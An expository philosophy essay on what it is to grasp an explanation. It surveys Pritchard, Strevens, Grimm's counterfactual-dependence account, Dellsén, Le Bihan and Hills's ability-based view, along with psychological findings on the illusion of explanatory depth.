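# Grasping an explanation: rival accounts, and whether grasp is more than reliable inference

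## What "grasp" is meant to add to knowing an explanation

Philosophers of knowledge and science commonly hold that understanding why something happened requires *grasping* the explanation, and many add that a person can know an explanation without grasping it. They disagree about what grasping is. Some take it to be an ability to reason with the explanation, or a way of seeing how one thing depends on another. David Bourget identifies it with a kind of conscious experience, and others suspect that "grasp" adds nothing to "know".

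Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, quotes an example that Duncan Pritchard used in 2010 to distinguish knowing from understanding. A house burns down because of faulty wiring. The owner knows this and understands why the house burned down. When the owner's young son asks why, the owner tells him. The boy believes the explanation, which is true, and he has it on good authority. By ordinary standards, he knows that the house burned down because of faulty wiring, and so he knows why it burned down. But he has no conception of how faulty wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard concludes that he does not understand why the house burned down.

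Hearing the cause from someone else does not fully explain the boy's failure to understand. In an example of Stephen Grimm's, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), someone arrives late for a meeting and gives the reason as "traffic". The listener seems to understand at once, because they already know how traffic delays people. An electrician who heard about the wiring would also have the relevant background knowledge, which the boy lacks.

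Grimm denies that the boy knows why the house burned down, and if he is right, the example does not separate knowledge from understanding. On another reading, the boy has both knowledge and a little understanding, since he can at least rule out lightning or a stray cigarette. Pritchard's view has some support from language. Alison Hills observes that French, German and several other languages also distinguish knowing why from understanding why, though Hannon finds this only suggestive. Whichever reading is right, the parent has something that the boy lacks, and the dispute about grasp is about what that is.

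*Understanding-why* is understanding why some particular thing is the case, such as why a house burned down. *Explanatory knowledge* is knowledge of a proposition of the form "q explains p" or "p because of q"; the boy has it, if Pritchard is right. *Grasp* is a placeholder for whatever relation to an explanation turns having the explanation into understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* calls understanding a whole subject, such as politics, "objectual understanding". That is a separate question, and so is whether understanding is compatible with falsehood, as when a physicist reasons from an ideal gas that does not exist, or with luck, as when a reader happens on the one accurate book in a room full of forgeries.

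### The simple view

In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) defends what he calls the simple view, that a person has scientific understanding of a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. He takes an explanation to be a set of propositions whose structure depends on one's theory of explanation. On Carl Hempel's theory, for instance, the propositions form a deductive argument that includes a law of nature and ends in a description of the thing to be explained. Grasping an explanation means grasping both that the states of affairs described by the propositions obtain and that the propositions have the required structure.

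Strevens accepts that grasping is a kind of understanding, but he denies that this makes the simple view circular. The view analyses understanding-why in terms of understanding-that, which is a different kind of understanding. You can understand *that* the cat is on the mat, fully aware of the cat, the mat and how the one sits on the other, without any idea how the cat got there.

Strevens uses two cases to argue that understanding requires grasp and not only knowledge. Someone with little chemistry can know that water is H2O even though the formula is, to them, only a label for some molecule or other. That person is in no position to understand water's chemical properties. For the second case, suppose for simplicity that Newton's theory of gravity is true, and take a student who knows Newton's laws and also knows that, given certain background conditions, they entail Kepler's laws of planetary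 motion. The student knows every proposition in an explanation of Kepler's laws, and knows that the propositions are related as an explanation requires. Yet the student may have a dim or garbled idea of what Newton's second law means, or may have learned from a reliable teacher that the entailment holds, with no idea how the derivation goes. Strevens thinks that in either case the student does not understand Kepler's laws, because the student lacks a direct mental apprehension of the facts and of the links between them.

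Someone who thinks understanding is a kind of knowledge can reply that the student who cannot follow the derivation doesn't know its intermediate steps, and that learning them might be enough for understanding. Hannon raises a possibility of this sort, and Kareem Khalifa defends one at length. Strevens allows that grasping might turn out to be a special kind of knowledge. So his cases establish that one can know an explanation, in some sense of "know", without understanding it, but they leave open whether further knowledge would bring understanding.

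In the 2013 paper, Strevens calls grasping the fundamental relation between mind and world and declines to analyse it, though in later work he proposes that it is an ability to recognise instances. He also responds to an example from Peter Lipton, in which someone plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and comes to understand why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, but can only show the model and cannot say what they have learned. Lipton took this to be understanding without an explanation. Strevens thinks the person does grasp an explanation but cannot state it. If he is right, failing to explain something aloud does not prove that a person has not grasped it, though it is usually fairly good evidence.

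### What people grasp, and what grasping is

Two questions about grasp are easy to confuse. The first is what someone grasps when they understand why the house burned down, which is a question about the object of grasp. The second is what it is to grasp that object, which is a question about the relation between the person and the object.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Jaegwon Kim in distinguishing two views of what people grasp when they grasp an explanation. Explanatory internalists hold that people grasp logical or semantic relations among the contents of their own beliefs. Kim treats Hempel's account as the model of this view. On that account, someone who understands why a metal bar has begun to rust sees that a sentence about the rust follows from sentences about the damp air and the bar's composition, together with a general law that connects them. Explanatory externalists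 hold that people grasp relations in the world, such as the rust's dependence on the moisture, which would exist whether or not anyone had beliefs about it. A *dependence relation* is one by which one thing fixes or changes another, and causation is the main example.

The two camps would describe the boy differently. For an internalist, he cannot see how "the house burned down" follows from "the wiring was faulty", because he lacks the general claims about current and heat that would join them. For an externalist, he has missed a process in the world, the one that runs from a bad connection through overheating to flames. In practice both descriptions tend to apply, and John Greco explains why they can by separating the object of understanding from its vehicle. When people use a map of Midtown Manhattan to grasp how the streets are laid out, the map is the vehicle and the streets are the object.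 Sentences and inferences could be vehicles in the same way. Strevens held something close to this in *Depth* (2008), where a deductive argument of the right sort mirrors a causal process, and a person who appreciates how the premises force the conclusion thereby appreciates how the causes forced the effect.

The question about the relation is harder, and most of the literature on grasp is about it. Belief is the least demanding candidate, but the boy already believes the right proposition, so anyone who accepts Pritchard's verdict has to require more. Knowledge is more demanding, and those who think it is enough must either deny that the boy has the relevant knowledge or grant him some understanding. Catherine Elgin, Henk de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld focus on abilities instead. In their view, people who grasp how things are connected can do things that others cannot. For example, a mechanic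 who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how changing one part will affect the rest. The remaining candidate is experience, the felt side of mental life. Deciding what people grasp does not settle which of these relations grasping is. Someone who thinks that people grasp real causal relations could still hold that they do so by knowing about them, by being able to reason about them, or by having them consciously in view.

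Any answer has to allow for degrees of understanding. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), treat it as part of common sense that the better someone understands a thing, the better they appreciate how its elements fit together. The boy, his parent and a fire investigator who worked out the cause from the debris might all know that faulty wiring burned the house down, yet it is natural to rank how well they understand the fire. Whether knowledge also comes in degrees is disputed. Jonathan Kvanvig and Hills deny that knowledge of a proposition does, while Berit Brogaard and Amber Riaz think that knowledge *why* does. If Kvanvig and Hills are right, the three cannot differ in how well they know that one proposition. They might still differ in how many related propositions they know, so degrees of understanding alone do not refute the idea that grasp is knowledge.

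Grasp also has an occurrent and a non-occurrent sense. *Occurrent* grasp is an episode, such as the moment when a student following a proof suddenly gets it. *Non-occurrent* grasp is the standing condition that remains afterwards, which the fire investigator has even while asleep. Ylikoski, in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), favours the standing sense and treats understanding as a lasting ability, where others have looked for a sensation or a moment of insight. Abilities persist through sleep, so this view explains how the sleeping investigator can still grasp why the house burned down, but it also has to explain what happens when the student gets the proof. A theory that makes grasp a conscious experience fits the student's case more easily but has to account for the sleeping investigator.

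### The feeling of understanding

Grasping an explanation usually brings a feeling of understanding, and for much of the twentieth century that feeling made philosophers of science distrust the notion of understanding. Hempel worried that a poor explanation could "give the questioner a sense of having attained some understanding" and still be useless to science, which needs objectively testable claims. Even a false explanation can easily produce the feeling. As Strevens points out, young-earth creationists surely have it about the Grand Canyon, which they believe a great flood carved in about a year.

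In 2002, J. D. Trout argued that people treat the sense of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct, though the feeling comes partly from overconfidence and hindsight bias. If so, the feeling is a poor guide to whether an explanation is any good. Trout later doubted that "understanding" names any unified thing. In a 2017 passage that Hannon quotes, he calls it "an unprincipled stew of states, processes, capacities, and goals".

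De Regt replied to the original worry by arguing that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the case with knowledge, noting that nobody confuses feeling sure with knowing, or concludes that knowledge is merely subjective because feeling sure is unreliable. Most philosophers now working on understanding have accepted the distinction, and it does seem to answer Hempel. It does not answer Trout's later doubt, because what we call understanding could be distinct from the feeling and still be several different states.

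Psychologists have measured how much the feeling and the ability can differ. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure of the best-known experiments, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper or a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation with no gaps between the steps. Next they answered a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could get right, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again on the same scale.

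People rated their understanding higher before they tried to explain than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People overestimated their grasp of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals, so general overconfidence does not fully explain the illusion. Other researchers have since found it in children, and in experts as well as novices.

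People who try to explain how a zipper works then rate their understanding of it lower, perhaps only partly because they discover gaps in what they know. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) ran three preregistered studies in which people tried to explain one thing and then re-rated their understanding of something unrelated. After struggling to explain a zipper, people also reported knowing less about how snow forms, although the attempt could hardly have revealed gaps in their knowledge of snow. People may also overrate their understanding at first partly because they misread the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests that when asked how well they understand how a device works, people may rate how well they can operate it, which is often very well.

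*Your Understanding Is My Understanding* reports four further experiments, which suggest that the feeling of understanding is tied even more loosely to having an explanation. Participants read about unfamiliar natural phenomena without being given explanations. They rated their own understanding higher when told that scientists understood the phenomenon. The effect vanished when the scientists were keeping their explanation secret, perhaps because people were counting explanations they could look up as ones they already had.

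These results are evidence against using people's reports of understanding as a test of grasp, and they support de Regt's separation. They bear less directly on what grasp is. An ability theorist can say that the ratings dropped because people found out they lacked the ability. The results don't obviously undermine Bourget's kind of theory either, because having an explanation consciously in view is different from feeling that one has understood it. Someone might have the feeling with almost nothing in view, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants perhaps did.

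### Grasp and reliable inference

Once the feeling is set aside, the natural measure of grasp is ability. *Inferential ability* is the ability to reason correctly both from a claim and to it, in familiar and new cases. Someone who can do this with the faulty wiring can work out that cutting the power in time would probably have saved the house, or can see scorch marks around a socket elsewhere and suspect the same cause. The boy can do neither, and the question is whether that is the only difference between him and his parent.

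Chen and colleagues illustrate the possible answers with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of past observations. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Many people would still credit EQUATION with the deeper understanding.

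Grasp might be *the same as* reliable inferential ability. In that case EQUATION has more grasp than the table because it can handle times the table leaves out, and a table big enough to match it on every question would have just as much. Grasp might be *more than* reliable inferential ability. Then even the enlarged table could lack it, perhaps because nothing in the table represents how distance depends on time, or because a table has no experiences. Or grasp might be *less than* reliable inferential ability, so that a person could have it while reasoning poorly or hardly at all. For example, someone might see for a moment how the wiring set the house on fire, then lose track of it before drawing any conclusions.

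## Grasp as seeing how one thing depends on another

Stephen Grimm has argued since 2005 that grasping an explanation means seeing how one thing depends on another. He is an externalist about what people grasp, so in the case of the house, they grasp the fire's dependence on the wiring. Someone who grasps this can tell how the outcome would have differed if the wiring had been different. Grimm mostly describes grasping as an ability, though he also talks about it as a kind of vision.

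Grimm's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal* (2005), already contains the main idea. It starts from the thought that two things that depend on each other are *modally* connected, where "modal" covers what could, must or would be the case. To grasp the connection is to be able to manipulate it in thought, and so to anticipate how a change in one thing would change the other. Grimm proposed that people have a special "grasping faculty" for this, with a distinctive and desirable feel. He called it only conditionally reliable, since alchemists and astrologers presumably used the same faculty. People's background beliefs largely determine whether it finds real dependences.

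### What-if questions

In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, Grimm (2006) argues for the ability with cases in which someone assents to an explanation without grasping it. The gauges in his 1991 Volkswagen go dead, and a mechanic tells him that the ignition switch is bad. He has an excellent reason to agree that the switch is the cause, but no idea how a bad switch could have that effect. A student who takes a proof on trust is in the same position, as is Strevens's student of Newton. Grimm adds that the student may still not grasp the proof even if the teacher vouches for every step. He concludes that someone can go on assenting to more claims indefinitely without getting a grasp.

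He suggests that the missing element is the ability to answer what James Woodward, a philosopher of causation, calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, which are about how the thing explained would change if the factors that explain it were different. In an example from Grimm's entry in *The Routledge Companion to Epistemology* (2011), a woman in a coffee shop jostles her table with her knee and her coffee spills. An onlooker who understands why it spilled can say whether it would also have spilled with a harder knock, or with no knock at all. Someone who only heard the cause from a reliable witness might be unable to answer either question. Grimm calls what the onlooker has a "modal sense or ability" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

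By 2014 Grimm required less for understanding. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, he gives the example of his eyes watering when he chops onions. He knows that the onions are responsible, and not the time of day or the colour of his shirt. A chemist who knows about the sulphur compounds can add that another vegetable with the same compounds would sting too, and that an onion without them would not. Grimm thinks that they both understand why his eyes are watering, and that the chemist understands it better. If knowing about the onions were not enough, he asks why knowing the chemistry would be, since there is always more basic physics underneath.

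Grimm treats Pritchard's boy the same way. If the boy sees that, other things being equal, there would have been no fire if the wiring had been sound, he has some understanding of why the house burned down, though the fire chief has much more. If he just accepts the chief's words, he has none. Grimm doubts that anyone can really believe a "because" claim just by accepting someone's words. A child who has no inkling that the wiring made a difference is perhaps only repeating them.

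A drawback of this reply is that it makes the least demanding kind of grasp very easy to achieve. The boy can usually infer "not without the wiring" from "because of the wiring" without knowing anything about electricity. The Volkswagen's owner presumably sees that the gauges would have worked with a good switch, so he now counts as understanding something too. (A reviewer made this point in 2006, and Grimm said he was sympathetic to it.) This position seems defensible, but it means that the boy and the fire chief differ mostly in how many what-if questions they can answer, and which ones.

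### Causal maps and dependency models

A map of the dependences makes it easier to identify those questions. Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, borrows the idea of a causal map from the psychologist Alison Gopnik. Each node stands for a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. The map for the spilled coffee has nodes for the time of day, the music, the colour of the cup, the position of the knee and the state of the coffee. The only arrow to the coffee comes from the knee. A map of the US House of Representatives would need far more nodes and arrows to cover how members introduce bills, who may speak when and how committees form. Grimm regards this as a difference of degree.

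He calls the maps "mobile" because their nodes are variables that can take different values. If the knee is set to "not nudging", the coffee changes to "not spilled". He then argues that a mind that takes up a mobile map must itself be mobile, meaning that it must be able to anticipate how changing one variable would affect the rest. On his view, accepting an expert's word that the map is accurate is not enough.

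The maps support conclusions about the mind less strongly than they seem to. Someone could memorise every node and arrow and never work out what follows from changing one of them. It seems right that this person would not yet understand the spill, but the reason is the same as in the Volkswagen case. The maps are more useful for stating exactly what a person who grasps a dependence should be able to do.

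In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén builds a general theory of understanding on similar structures. A *dependency model* represents the network of dependence relations in which a phenomenon stands. A person understands the phenomenon if and only if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive dependency model of it, where what counts as sufficient varies with context. The more accurate and comprehensive the model is, the better they understand the phenomenon. Improving a model in one of these respects sometimes requires making it worse in the other. For example, an idealised model of a gas may include some false assumptions in order to cover more of the gas's behaviour.

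Dellsén's theory is about understanding phenomena such as Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, and he denies that such understanding always requires an explanation. He says he uses "grasp" as shorthand for whatever relation holds between the mind and the model. He therefore gives an account of what people grasp but leaves open what grasping is. At least one recent criticism of the theory is also about what people grasp. Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, object that the account does not ensure that the dependences a person must grasp are connected to science in the right way.

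On Dellsén's account, a good model represents both which things depend on which others and which do not, and this matters a good deal for understanding-why.

### A barometer with a forced needle

Suppose that air pressure, P, has two effects. It moves the needle of a barometer, whose reading, B, always equals the pressure, and it determines whether there is a storm:

- B = P
- a storm comes if P is below 1000

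Two forecasters use the barometer. One has noticed that storms come when the needle is below 1000, and predicts accordingly. This forecaster is never wrong in normal conditions, because the needle is below 1000 exactly when the pressure is. The other forecaster knows that the needle and the storm each depend on the pressure, but not on each other. A map of the case would have arrows from the pressure to the needle and to the storm, and none between those two.

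One day the pressure is 1020, and someone opens the case and forces the needle to 980. Both forecasters know about the tampering. The one who relies on the correlation sees a reading below 1000 and predicts a storm. The other reasons that forcing the needle has overridden the link between B and P, so B is now 980 whatever the pressure is. The tampering hasn't changed P, which is still 1020, and the storm depends only on P, so this forecaster correctly predicts no storm. If someone instead jams the needle at 1020 and the pressure then falls to 990, the first forecaster wrongly predicts a calm day.

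Before the tampering, the two could have had identical records over thousands of days, so a perfect record in normal conditions is compatible with having no grasp of the dependence. The correlation is a good guide as long as nothing interferes with the process that produces it, but what-if questions are often about what would happen if something did.

These questions need careful wording. "What if the needle had read 980?" could be about an ordinary day with low pressure, and then both forecasters would be right to answer "there would have been a storm." They disagree only when the question is about moving the needle while the pressure stays the same, which is the kind of question Woodward has in mind. The wording also matters for the house fire. If an arsonist was waiting to set the house alight if the wiring didn't, the house would have burned down even with sound wiring, but the faulty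 wiring still caused the fire. The simple test of "no faulty wiring, no fire" therefore gives the wrong result. To get the right one, a person has to consider changing the wiring while holding the arsonist's plans fixed and the matches unused.

So Grimm's account requires reliable inference about interventions, which is different from reliable inference from correlations. It is harder to say whether this involves anything more than inference. The successful forecaster replaced one equation, left the other alone and worked out the result, and a simple program could do the same. Grasp goes beyond "reliable inferential ability" if that means getting things right in normal conditions, but if it also includes getting things right under interference, the barometer example gives no reason to think that grasp is anything more.

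Grimm's wording supports both views. In 2015 he described grasp as "an ability to make modal inferences", which makes it a demanding kind of inferential ability. In 2014 he wrote that a person who sees how things are related will "characteristically" be able to answer what-if questions, which suggests that the ability follows from the seeing. We could settle the matter with a clear case of someone who could answer every what-if question about the barometer and still failed to see how the storm depends on the pressure. Without such a case, it is difficult to say what the seeing contributes.

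There is also some reason to doubt that grasp requires a special faculty. According to *Counterfactuals, Modal Knowledge, and Understanding*, Timothy Williamson holds that our capacity to know what is possible or necessary is a by-product of an ordinary skill, supposing that something were different and working out the consequences. People use this skill whenever they wonder whether leaving earlier would have got them there on time. If Williamson is right, the second forecaster needs only this ordinary skill. Emily Sullivan goes further, arguing that even knowing that a traffic light is red involves an ability to track changes. These points count against the need for a separate faculty to explain grasp, but not against the idea that grasp is an ability to reason about what would change.

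### The argument from a priori knowledge

In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm makes his fullest case for a kind of seeing that goes beyond assent. He draws an analogy with a priori knowledge, which does not rest on experience.

1. A person can know a necessary truth without knowing it a priori. Someone who trusts a calculator knows that 207 + 86 = 293, which could not have been false, but knows it only on the calculator's authority.
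2. It does not help to tell this person that the sum is *necessarily* 293, because they can accept that on authority too.
3. To know it a priori, they must see the necessity for themselves, which means apprehending that there is no possible world in which 207 and 86 add up to anything else. Laurence BonJour and others attribute this to a power of rational insight.
4. What they see is in the first instance a relation among the things themselves. The proposition that describes the relation is secondary.
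5. "Knowledge of causes" is ambiguous in a parallel way. It can mean accepting a causal proposition on reliable grounds, or it can mean seeing how cause and effect are modally related.
6. Someone who sees how cause and effect are related has at least some understanding of why the effect occurred.

Grimm concludes that understanding-why is knowledge of causes, as Aristotle and many later philosophers thought, provided that this knowledge involves seeing how one thing depends on another. If he is right, cases like Pritchard's show only that accepting a causal proposition is not enough for understanding.

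In a 1998 book, BonJour took the objects of insight to be propositions. He came to think that insight is directed at relations after Paul Boghossian drew his attention to Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion, and giving it further premises to accept never helps. Boghossian took this to show that no amount of assent adds up to seeing that a conclusion follows. On BonJour's later view, when we realise that nothing can be red and green all over, we first apprehend how one colour excludes the other, and only then the proposition that it does.

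Carroll's story seems to show that grasping differs from having one more belief. But it fits an inferential theory of grasp at least as well as it fits Grimm's account. The tortoise never infers the conclusion from the premises. If it started making that inference, and similar ones elsewhere, it is not obvious that it would still be missing anything.

Pritchard made a different objection in 2014, that Grimm's analogy between a priori knowledge and knowledge of causes breaks down. He argues that a priori knowledge, as Grimm describes it, requires rational insight. But nobody learns a priori that faulty wiring causes fires, so knowledge of causes, by its nature, does not come from rational insight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as perhaps the strongest of Pritchard's criticisms.

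Grimm had said that his claim about causes can stand without the claim about a priori knowledge. That seems fair, since someone who doesn't believe in rational insight can still distinguish seeing the dependence from taking a causal claim on trust. But the objection removes the best available model of what the seeing is. The successful forecaster had to learn from experience, her own or other people's, that pressure moves the needle. She can work out by thought alone only what follows from that, and this looks like inference.

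One of Grimm's own examples from 2006 suggests the same thing. You find that your refrigerator is warm, notice that its cord is unplugged, and think you understand why it stopped working. In fact it had a short circuit, and someone unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. You seem to see that the breakdown depended on the plug just as clearly as you would if it really had. In both this mistaken case and a successful one, you reason from a picture of how things are connected, and the main difference is whether the picture is accurate. Grimm partly concedes this in a footnote to the 2014 paper, where he allows that the object of understanding might be better described as our mental model of the relationships.

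### Dependence without causes

Many explanations do not mention causes. Two of David-Hillel Ruben's examples are that St Francis was a good man because he was benevolent and that a painting is beautiful because of its colour composition. It seems more natural to say that St Francis's goodness consisted in his benevolence, which did not cause it in the way that a knock causes a spill.

Grimm responds by widening the account from causation to dependence in general. He follows Jaegwon Kim, who treats causal dependence as one kind of dependence among several. The properties of a whole depend on those of its parts, and Xanthippe's becoming a widow depended on Socrates' death, although his death exerted no force on her. Grimm is willing to keep the phrase "knowledge of causes" as long as "cause" covers all of these, and says the choice of label is only a matter of terminology.

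In most of the new cases, someone who can answer what-if questions has plausibly grasped the dependence. For example, if Socrates had lived, Xanthippe would not have been a widow then, and if the two had never married, his death would not have made her one. If the painting's colours had been different, it might have been dull.

Mathematics is harder to fit to this account, though some of it does fit. The sum of any three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by three because it is three times the middle number. A student who grasps this can say what happens with five numbers, whose sum is five times the middle one, and with four, which have no middle number and whose sum always leaves a remainder of two when divided by four. The student is varying how many numbers there are and can see what changes as a result.

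A single necessary truth has nothing comparable that can be varied. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that understanding why 2 × 2 = 4 might involve grasping some non-causal dependence, and Dellsén likewise counts the relation between an axiom and a theorem it explains as a possible case of dependence. But 2 × 2 could not have been anything other than 4, and on the standard theory of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, any claim about what would be the case if something impossible were true is trivially true. "If 2 × 2 were not 4, arithmetic would be unchanged" and its opposite are then both true, so answers to such questions could not distinguish a person who grasps the truth from one who doesn't.

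Grimm could reject the standard theory, as some philosophers do. Or he could say that in these cases grasp is seeing that things could *not* have been otherwise, which is how he describes a priori insight. This sort of grasp would be quite different from anticipating changes. To test whether a student has it, a teacher would probably ask for the derivation, and perhaps for a similar one with different numbers. Those requests also test inference, but from premises to a conclusion rather than from a change to its effects.

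### Spaces of possibility

Other philosophers have extended the modal idea beyond actual dependences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Robert Nozick, who wrote in 1981 that explanation shows a thing's actual connections, while understanding places it in "a network of possibility" by showing the connections it would have to things that are not actual.

Le Bihan's *Enlightening falsehoods* develops this idea into a theory of what scientists gain from models they know to be false. A person has some *modal understanding* of a phenomenon if and only if they know how to navigate some of its possibility space. This space contains the dependence structures that could produce all or part of the phenomenon in any possible world, and the relations among those structures.

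Le Bihan describes three levels of navigation. For gases, the most basic level is knowing how one possible structure produces some of their behaviour. One such structure is the ideal gas, whose molecules are points that do not attract one another and whose energy is all in the molecules' motion. The next level is knowing how different structures are related. In the van der Waals model, the molecules have a size and attract one another, and someone at this level knows why these changes account for behaviour the ideal gas model leaves out, such as condensing into a liquid.

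At the highest level, one knows what constrains every structure in the space. The third law of thermodynamics, as Le Bihan uses it, states that entropy approaches zero as temperature does. The energy of an ideal gas is U = (3/2)NRT, where N is the amount of gas, R a constant and T the temperature. U therefore changes with temperature at a rate of (3/2)NR, however cold the gas gets. The entropy varies with the logarithm of U, so it does not approach zero as the third law requires, and no real gas can remain ideal at very low temperatures. Physicists can learn about such constraints without learning what produces the phenomenon. Bell's theorem, for example, rules out theories of quantum phenomena that are local and give each experiment a single outcome, but it does not show which theory is correct.

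Le Bihan, like Grimm, thinks of this as know-how. People show it by answering what-if questions, defending their view under criticism and recognising the same type of structure elsewhere. But it cannot be sufficient for understanding-why. A trainee fire investigator might know how faulty wiring, lightning or a cigarette could each have burned the house down, how the three would differ, and that no fire could have spread without oxygen. The trainee can navigate much of the possibility space, and understands house fires far better than Pritchard's boy does. But the trainee does not understand why this house burned down until they learn that faulty wiring caused the fire.

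## Grasp as a set of abilities to explain, infer and apply

Alison Hills holds that to grasp an explanation is to have a set of abilities to use it, so she has no need for the kind of seeing that Grimm describes. Hills, a moral philosopher, first used the account to explain a puzzle about advice. Few people mind relying on a friend for the time of a train, but many find it odd to conclude that eating meat is wrong only because a friend says so. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills argues that the friend can pass on knowledge that eating meat is wrong, but usually not an understanding of why it is, and that people have reason to want the understanding. She developed the account further in *Understanding Why* (2016).

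Catherine Elgin connected understanding with abilities in 1996, before Hills did, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. De Regt holds a related view about scientific theories, and Wilkenfeld holds one about mental representations. Hills's version is easier to test than most because she lists the abilities and ties them to a single explanation.

### Cognitive control

Hills starts from the literal meaning of "grasp". Someone who grasps a ball has it under control and can turn it round, throw it or put it down. Hills thinks that someone who grasps a reason why has similar control over the relation between two propositions, p and q, where q is the reason why p. She calls this *cognitive control*. A person who has it can "treat q as the reason why p", which takes more than believing or even knowing that q is the reason.

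In her main example, p is that it is right to give money to charity, and q is that we owe assistance to the very needy. The abilities also extend to a similar pair, p′ and q′. Suppose that p′ is that it is right to stop for a stranger who has collapsed in the street, and q′ is that the stranger urgently needs help that we can give. Kenneth Boyd quotes the full list of six abilities in *Testifying Understanding*. Applied to this example, they are:

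1. *Following someone else's explanation of why p.* A friend says that some people lack food and medicine, that donations would get these to them, and that we owe them this help. The listener can tell how each point supports the conclusion.
2. *Explaining why p in one's own words.* The listener can drop the friend's phrases and say, for instance, that a small sum matters far more to someone without clean water than to most donors.
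3. *Concluding that p, or that probably p, from q.* Someone who has never thought about charity accepts that we owe assistance to the very needy, and works out that it is right to give.
4. *Concluding that p′, or that probably p′, from q′.* On learning how badly the stranger needs help, the same person works out that it is right to stop.
5. *Supplying q, given p.* Asked why it is right to give, the person cites the recipients' need, and not the tax relief or the donor's reputation.
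6. *Supplying q′, given p′.* Asked why it is right to stop for the stranger, the person can say why.

A man might believe, only because a friend told him, that it is right to give to charity because we owe assistance to the very needy. He may have only a vague idea of how the two claims are related. He still has some of the abilities on the list. When asked why it is right to give, he can repeat what his friend said. He can also infer p from q, since he remembers that they go together.

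He has more trouble with the rest. He cannot put the explanation in other words without risking a mistake, and he does not see that the same sort of reason applies to the stranger in the street. He also does not realise when the reason fails to apply. Many English private schools are registered charities, and he may think the needs of the very poor are a reason to give to them too.

### Testing the list

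Probably not every ability on the list is necessary for understanding. The person who learned from Lipton's orrery why planets seem to move backwards could not put it into words, and a stroke can take away someone's speech without obviously taking away what they understood the day before. Grimm accepts that understanding can be inarticulate. Others find this hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is easier to accept that someone can know the sex of a chick without being able to say how they can tell than that someone understands the US Civil War but cannot explain any of it. Hills could reply that the stroke patient still has the ability to explain and lacks only the means to use it. The orrery case is harder for Hills to answer, because that person never had the words for an explanation.

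Requiring the ability to infer p from q raises a different problem. Most faulty wiring never burns a house down, so someone who hears only that a house has faulty wiring should not conclude that it has burned down, or even that it probably has. An electrician is less likely than most people to make that mistake, yet can understand perfectly well that faulty wiring is why this house burned down. Michael Scriven made a similar point in 1959 about paresis, a late complication of syphilis. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, but most of them do not, so syphilis can explain a case of paresis that nobody could have predicted. Hills could probably solve the problem by changing the list, either to include more of the circumstances in q or to require only that people see that q makes p more likely.

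Going from p to q has a similar problem, since nobody can tell from the bare fact that a house burned down what caused it. A fire investigator has to examine the debris first. So the ability must be to give the right explanation when the relevant evidence is available. These problems mostly disappear in the charity example, where a full description of the case already contains the reasons. The list seems to suit moral explanations, which people can often find by thinking, better than causal ones. (Christoph Kelp has a more general objection to requiring abilities, based on an agent who knows everything and does nothing.)

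The abilities that deal with similar cases do the most to distinguish someone who understands from the man who trusts his friend, but how well they do this depends on what counts as similar. If a similar case can differ only in name, the man passes easily, because he can repeat about one famine charity what his friend said about another. If any case where need matters counts as similar, nobody passes. Surface resemblance is little help either, because the reason for giving to famine relief also applies to calling an ambulance but not to donating to a private school, even though the school donation looks more like famine relief.

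Similar cases must therefore be similar in the respects that matter to the explanation. I don't think this makes the account circular, because facts about the explanation determine which respects matter, regardless of what the person being tested believes. But it means that only someone who already understands the explanation can write a good test of whether others understand it.

 

How far Hills's account differs from Grimm's also depends on which cases count as similar. A forecaster might correctly explain ordinary storms by low air pressure but still make a mistake when someone moves the barometer's needle by hand. If this case counts as similar to the ordinary ones, cognitive control includes the ability to reason about interventions, and the two accounts require nearly the same thing. Otherwise, someone could have all six abilities and still be unable to answer some of Grimm's what-if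 questions.

Whether someone understands also depends on how well they must exercise these abilities. Even Pritchard's boy might pass a low threshold, since he could guess that bad wiring also caused a fire next door. His parent might fail if the threshold is high, because many parents could not say why some electrical faults start fires and others only trip a switch. Hills can reasonably say, as Dellsén does, that understanding comes in degrees and that the context determines how much is enough. But then the list of abilities alone does not settle whether the boy understands.

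Two objections suggest that the six abilities are not sufficient for moral understanding. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a vital medicine and raise its price. The manager knows, and can explain, that this would be wrong because he could not justify it to the people who could no longer afford the medicine. But he sees no reason to care whether he can justify what he does, and concludes that he should raise the price. Dishaw contrasts him with a weak-willed manager who concludes that he should not raise the price but does it anyway. Only the first manager draws the wrong conclusion, so his fault is partly one of understanding and not just of motivation.

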